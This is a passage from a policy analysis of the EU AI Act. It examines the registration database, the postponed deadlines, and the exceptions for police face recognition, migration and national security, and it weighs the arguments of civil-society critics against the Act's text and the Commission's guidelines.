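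Parliament and the Council say the cut is meant to reduce costs and make registration more proportionate. They argue that these systems pose no significant risk if they meet the conditions, and that authorities can still request the full assessment. The first argument depends on the provider having classified its system correctly, which the entry is supposed to help people check. The second is better, but being able to request the assessment helps only authorities. Parliament and the Council give no estimate of the savings, which are probably small, since the provider has to write the assessment anyway and presumably knows where it sells its product.

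In the August 2024 report, Iwańska and colleagues wanted campaigners to search the database for exempted systems, work with groups in other countries to find out whether similar systems were exempt there, and present the discrepancies to the Commission and national authorities. They also hoped to find providers to complain about. Without the list of countries, a Dutch group cannot search for exempted systems sold in the Netherlands or tell which foreign groups to contact. It also cannot look for these systems' users, because public authorities do not register their use of exempted systems.

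Campaigners can still compare products. If one company registers its tool for sorting job applications as high-risk and a competitor claims an exemption for a similar tool, the database will show the difference. Campaigners can then ask the second company for its reasons, since its contact details are public, or complain to an authority. But they will have to find out from other sources where the tool is used. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis with ECNL and other groups, points out that regulators will also find it harder to check exemptions. An authority may not be able to tell from an entry whether the system is on sale in its country.

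The plan was unlikely to work for policing and migration even before the Omnibus. Exempted systems in these areas go into the register's non-public section, where even the authorities have to ask for the assessment to find out which condition the provider relies on.

### The delay and older systems

Campaigners also have to wait longer, because the rules for the uses in Annex III were postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That is a delay of 16 months, although ECNL and EDRi both give it as 15. The article that establishes the database still applies from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71*. But the rules in Article 6 that determine which systems are high-risk or exempt start only in December 2027, so in practice nobody has to enter anything before then. Iwańska and colleagues had planned to begin their monitoring in 2026.

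Parliament and the Council argued that applying the rules before standards, guidance and authorities were ready would have raised costs considerably. This is a serious argument for delaying the technical requirements, because providers need to know what counts as accurate or robust enough, but a weaker one for delaying registration. A city can enter its name and a link to a product without a technical standard, though a provider considering an exemption would reasonably have wanted the Commission's guidelines first. EDRi and its partners argue that the EU should have addressed the lack of preparation with guidance and resources instead of reopening the law.

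The delay also lets more systems stay out of the database, because the exemption for older systems covers registration as well as FRIAs. Systems intended for public authorities have a 2030 deadline, which the joint analysis in June includes but ECNL's May statement leaves out. If the city buys its welfare tool in 2027, residents may have to wait until 2030 to read about it in the database, and a private employer's older recruitment software may never appear there.

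Exempted tools may not be covered even by the 2030 deadline, which applies only to high-risk systems. Providers must register exempted tools before putting them on the market, but the Act does not clearly require them to register tools they have already sold. An asylum office could buy the summarising tool in 2027 and still be using it in 2031 without the tool ever appearing in the database.

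## Exemptions for police, migration control and national security

Besides allowing secrecy in the register, the AI Act gives police forces and border authorities exceptions to the bans in Article 5, which have applied since 2 February 2025. Governments also obtained an exemption from the whole Act for national security.

### Live face recognition in public

Article 5 forbids the police to use remote biometric identification live in publicly accessible places. A system of this kind compares the faces of people passing a camera with a database, without their active involvement. There are three exceptions. The police may use such a system where it is strictly necessary:

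- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- to find or identify someone suspected of a crime listed in Annex II of the Act, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

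The exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law allowing live face recognition for one or more of these purposes. Elsewhere the ban is complete. Once such a law is in place, the police force must carry out a FRIA and register the system in the non-public part of the EU database. A judge or an independent administrative authority must also approve each use in advance and limit it to the time, area and people that are strictly necessary.

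In an urgent case, the police may start using the system before they have approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They may also register the system later. Article 5 does not let them skip or postpone the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), although Day and colleagues wrote that police could skip it in urgent cases, and Iwańska and colleagues wrote that they could delay it. The police assess the system once, before first using it, so they have little reason to skip the assessment in an emergency.

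These police forces are also an exception to the general postponement of FRIAs. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), they have had to carry out the assessment since February 2025. The Commission also expects them to examine whether the system is necessary and proportionate and whether a less intrusive method would work, which Article 27 does not explicitly require of other deployers.

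### A ban or a route to legal use?

ECNL mainly objected that the exceptions could help governments legalise what the ban was meant to stop. Day and colleagues noted that national authorities had already used data protection law to prohibit particular uses of face recognition. They feared that governments would now cite the AI Act to legitimise such uses through national laws, and that police would identify, harass or arrest protesters. Iwańska and colleagues warned of a "blueprint" for mass biometric surveillance, but Svenja Hahn, a liberal who negotiated for Parliament, said the deal had prevented such surveillance.

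The European Commission gives Hahn considerable support. According to its guidelines, police may not use live face recognition to catch a shoplifter, because shoplifting is not a listed crime. They may not compare everyone entering a festival with a watchlist in the hope of finding wanted criminals. But if they have a photograph of a man wanted for drug trafficking and reason to believe he will be there, they may be able to use live face recognition to look for him. General crime prevention and worries about overcrowding are not enough to justify its use, and the search area should not normally cover a whole city.

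If police and judges follow this reading, police cannot scan everyone in a public place indefinitely. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. Even a search for one man involves scanning the faces of everyone who walks past. The Commission also accepts that police may install cameras capable of face recognition at a city's main station without a judge's approval. They need approval only for each use of face recognition. Once the cameras are in place, protection against wider use depends heavily on the judge.

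Hahn's claim is weaker for recorded footage, because the ban covers only live identification. The Commission considers identification no longer live at least when the person has probably left the place where they were filmed. Police could therefore film a demonstration and identify people in it afterwards. In December 2023 ECNL did not know which crimes would be serious enough to justify this. Article 26 of the Act lets police search recordings for a person suspected or convicted of any criminal offence, however minor, generally with approval that they must request within 48 hours. The article forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat of one or a missing person, but these rules do not start until December 2027.

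In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that banned Pride marches and let police identify participants by face recognition. Attending a banned march is not a crime listed in Annex II, so police may not use live face recognition to identify marchers for that reason. Article 5 does not stop police from identifying them later from recordings, although human rights and data protection law may.

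National laws will decide much of this argument. In August 2024 Iwańska and colleagues expected most governments to authorise live face recognition, but only Ireland and Sweden had begun to prepare laws. They thought Germany and Austria might choose stricter rules or a full ban, as the Act allows. A Czech proposal on face recognition at airports is a useful test of what the Act permits. The Commission's guidelines treat an airport's common areas as publicly accessible, but not the area where officers check passports. A law that let police compare every passenger in the departure hall with a permanent watchlist would be hard to reconcile with the guidelines, because police need a specific target and separate approval for each use.

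The critics are right that Article 5 sets out what a law permitting live face recognition must contain. But it also stops governments from allowing the technology on looser terms. A police force that previously relied on general powers now needs a specific law and a judge's approval. Data protection law still applies.

### Emotions, sensitive traits and predictions of crime

The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Act treats such systems as high-risk in other settings, including policing and borders. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban normally doesn't cover a system that scans a crowd for angry faces, even though it may also scan security staff at work. Iwańska and colleagues add that police are exempt from having to tell people when they use emotion recognition in investigations. ECNL's 2023 objection therefore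 still applies: if the technology is too unreliable and intrusive for a manager to use on an employee, it is difficult to see why an officer may use it on an asylum seeker, who has more to lose.

ECNL's own texts differ on the exceptions to the Act's rules on biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by features such as their face or gait. The Act bans systems that do this to infer a person's race, political views, religious or philosophical convictions, union membership, sexuality or sex life. In April 2024, Day and colleagues described a "blanket exception for law enforcement". In August, Iwańska and colleagues described an exception only for "labelling or filtering" lawfully acquired biometric datasets.

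The disagreement comes from the wording of *Article 5*, which says the ban does not cover labelling or filtering such datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The exception is for sorting data, not for sorting individual people, which is what the ban covers, but its last words, read alone, could exempt almost anything the police do. The recital that explains it gives the example of arranging images by hair or eye colour, which police can use in their work. The European Commission also reads the exception narrowly. It would let police filter suspected child abuse images by age, scars or eye colour to help identify victims, but it lists a system that claims to deduce someone's religion from their face as prohibited, with no general exemption for police.

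The August version is therefore the better reading, although police lawyers could use the drafting to argue otherwise. Day and colleagues also chose a weak example, the video surveillance that France introduced for the 2024 Olympics. Its purpose was to identify security threats, so even without an exception the ban would not have covered it unless it also inferred race, religion or another listed trait. The stronger criticism, made in the August report, is that the list of traits omits gender identity, health and disability.

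The ban on predictive policing is narrow too. It covers only systems that predict a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. It does not cover predictions about places, so police can still use software that sends more patrols to a particular neighbourhood. Iwańska and colleagues say this kind of prediction is widely used in the EU and has reinforced racism in policing. If officers record more offences where they patrol more, the system may send them back to the same streets.

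Both ECNL papers make the other exception sound wider than it is. They say the ban does not apply when a system supports a police officer's assessment of someone's involvement in a crime. But the Act also requires that this assessment already rest on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity, so a police force cannot avoid the ban just by having an officer approve each score. According to the European Commission, any other information used with a profile must be "real, substantial and meaningful" to take a system outside the ban. For example, the Commission says a police tool is likely to be illegal if it rates children as likely future offenders partly because a sibling or friend has a high score.

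Statewatch's *Automating Authority* gives some evidence of how the police obtained their exceptions. It quotes a document about the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers. According to the document, the group's lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics and on publishing details of police systems. This supports the earlier claim by Day and colleagues that police representatives greatly influenced the Act, for which they gave no details. It does not support the claim about industry.

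### People on the move

Article 5 contains no ban designed for migration, and Day and colleagues' claim that the Act "fails to prohibit any use of AI in the area of migration" is true only in that sense. The article's general bans also bind border authorities, so an asylum office may not use a system that infers applicants' religion from their faces. But the practices that most worried ECNL remain legal, including AI polygraphs, tools that score visa or asylum applicants for risk, and forecasts of migration movements, which governments could use to turn people back. The first two are on the Act's high-risk list.

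The ban on live face recognition also does not apply at border crossing points, because the Commission's guidelines do not treat them as publicly accessible places. Travellers have more protection from live identification on their way there, since the street leading to a crossing point or a nearby forest normally does count as publicly accessible.

Under Article 111 of the Act as adopted in 2024, AI components put into service in the EU's own large databases before August 2027 do not have to comply until 31 December 2030. These databases include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, the Schengen Information System, which circulates alerts about people and objects, and ETIAS, which screens travellers who do not need a visa. The bans in Article 5 still apply in the meantime, although Statewatch calls the delay a total exemption. The delay matters because the agency that runs the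 databases is building tools to profile travellers algorithmically. The bans barely restrict such tools, and the delay postpones the safeguards for high-risk systems, such as data quality and human oversight.

Migrants also have difficulty using the remedies the Act provides. A person refused permission to travel may be outside the EU, with no lawyer there and no public record of the system that assessed them. *Automating Authority* criticises the Act for excluding people outside the EU from its protections even though some EU systems explicitly target them.

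### What the national security exemption covers

Article 2 excludes AI systems from the Act if companies or authorities place them on the market, put them into service or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether an intelligence agency or a private contractor runs the system. An agency could therefore use live face recognition in a public square without the national law, impact assessment or judge's approval that the Act requires for police use.

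The national security exemption depends on a system's purpose. The Act covers police work, even when it concerns public security, and it covers the EU's police agency, Europol, and its border agency, Frontex. If a company sells the same face recognition system to a police force and an intelligence agency, the company must meet the Act's requirements for the product and the police must follow the rules on using it, because policing is one of the system's purposes. The intelligence agency's use is exempt. If the agency instead lends the police a system made only for national security, the police must check that it complies with the Act before using it.

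The national security exemption is narrower than Iwańska and colleagues described. They wrote that the Act excludes systems eventually used for national security "regardless of their initial purpose". That is correct for a security agency's use of a system, but the Act still applies to a company that sells a dual-use product.

They also wrote that national security has no clear definition. The Court of Justice does define it, and the Commission repeats that definition: protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. But preventing terrorism is also police work. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains that the court distinguishes a serious threat that is present or foreseeable from the general and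 permanent risk of crime and disorder. A developer cannot apply that test to a product in advance. An EDRi post on ECNL's proposed amendments to Article 2 similarly argued that developers could not tell whether a system would be used to investigate drug crime or a bomb threat.

Vogiatzoglou doubts that governments will rely on the exemption much, because companies may find it unprofitable to build separate products for intelligence agencies. That is somewhat reassuring about the quality of the technology, but less so about its use, because an agency can buy a fully compliant product and still avoid the rules on impact assessments and prior approval.

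### The legal argument over Article 2

Governments based the exemption on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. ECNL replied that this does not exempt every security measure from EU law. It said EU case law requires a case-by-case assessment, which ECNL and its allies had asked for in 2023.

Two judgments of 6 October 2020 provide the main support. *Privacy International* concerned British powers to make telecoms companies pass customers' data to intelligence agencies, and *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies store such data. The court rejected governments' argument that these matters lay outside EU law, holding that a national security purpose cannot by itself make EU law inapplicable. In *La Quadrature du Net* it allowed a state to order companies to store everyone's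 traffic and location data, but only for a limited period, subject to effective independent review, and while the state faces a serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable. This is close to the case-by-case approach ECNL wanted.

But the court did not extend this control to everything an intelligence agency does. It distinguished duties imposed on private companies from measures the state carries out itself. Vogiatzoglou therefore thinks the conflict with Article 2 arises because the article covers private contractors as well as state bodies. On this reading, the case law supports ECNL best when a company supplies data or runs the system, and much less when an agency runs its own system with its own data.

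In both cases the court was interpreting a directive that already regulated telecoms companies, whereas legislators chose not to regulate national security uses in the AI Act. The EU is generally free not to regulate a subject, and the Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law, so it may not apply to a use that no EU law covers. The judgments undermine the governments' claim that the Treaty required a blanket exemption, but they do not clearly show that the Treaty forbade one. EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* makes the more defensible argument that the Treaty does not require complete exclusion.

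Other laws can still protect people, so Day and colleagues went too far in calling the result a "rights-free zone". Data protection law can still apply where an agency uses personal data that private companies collected. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, and in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using face recognition to identify a peaceful protester. But people lose the Act's preventive protection. They would have to discover a secret system and then challenge it in court, and Day and colleagues are right that it is unclear how they could do this.

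In December 2023 ECNL also said that a poll it had commissioned showed that a blanket exemption went against citizens' expectations, but it gave no figures in the statement. A poll can show that the exemption was unpopular, but not whether the Treaty allowed it.

### Attempts to challenge the exemption, and its influence abroad

The quickest way to test the legal argument would have been an action for annulment, in which the Court of Justice can strike down all or part of an EU law. Iwańska and colleagues considered such actions against both Article 2 and the exceptions for live face recognition. Campaigners would have needed a member state to bring the case within about two months of the Act's publication in July 2024. For face recognition, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, might also have been able to bring it, and had called for a full ban. Iwańska and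 colleagues thought Austria might be worth approaching about face recognition. On national security they conceded that "this might be a lost battle", since no country had firmly opposed the exemption in the negotiations.

That deadline passed in September 2024. The remaining route is slower because someone must challenge a particular system in a national court and persuade the judges to refer the question to the Court of Justice. Because these systems are secret, finding a suitable case may be harder than making the legal argument. ECNL has continued to collect evidence. Its *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation* reports that governments easily stretch the definition of national security and invoke it to avoid scrutiny of their AI systems.

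Day and colleagues also blamed the Act for a similar exemption in the AI convention of the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which all EU countries belong. They said the Act's final text "tipped the scales". Negotiators did finish the convention after the deal on the Act, but EU governments took part in both negotiations and wanted the same freedom in each, so they might have secured the exemption anyway. According to Vogiatzoglou, the convention's exemption comes with a reminder that governments must still respect their international human rights obligations, a difference from the Act that matters to ECNL's case.
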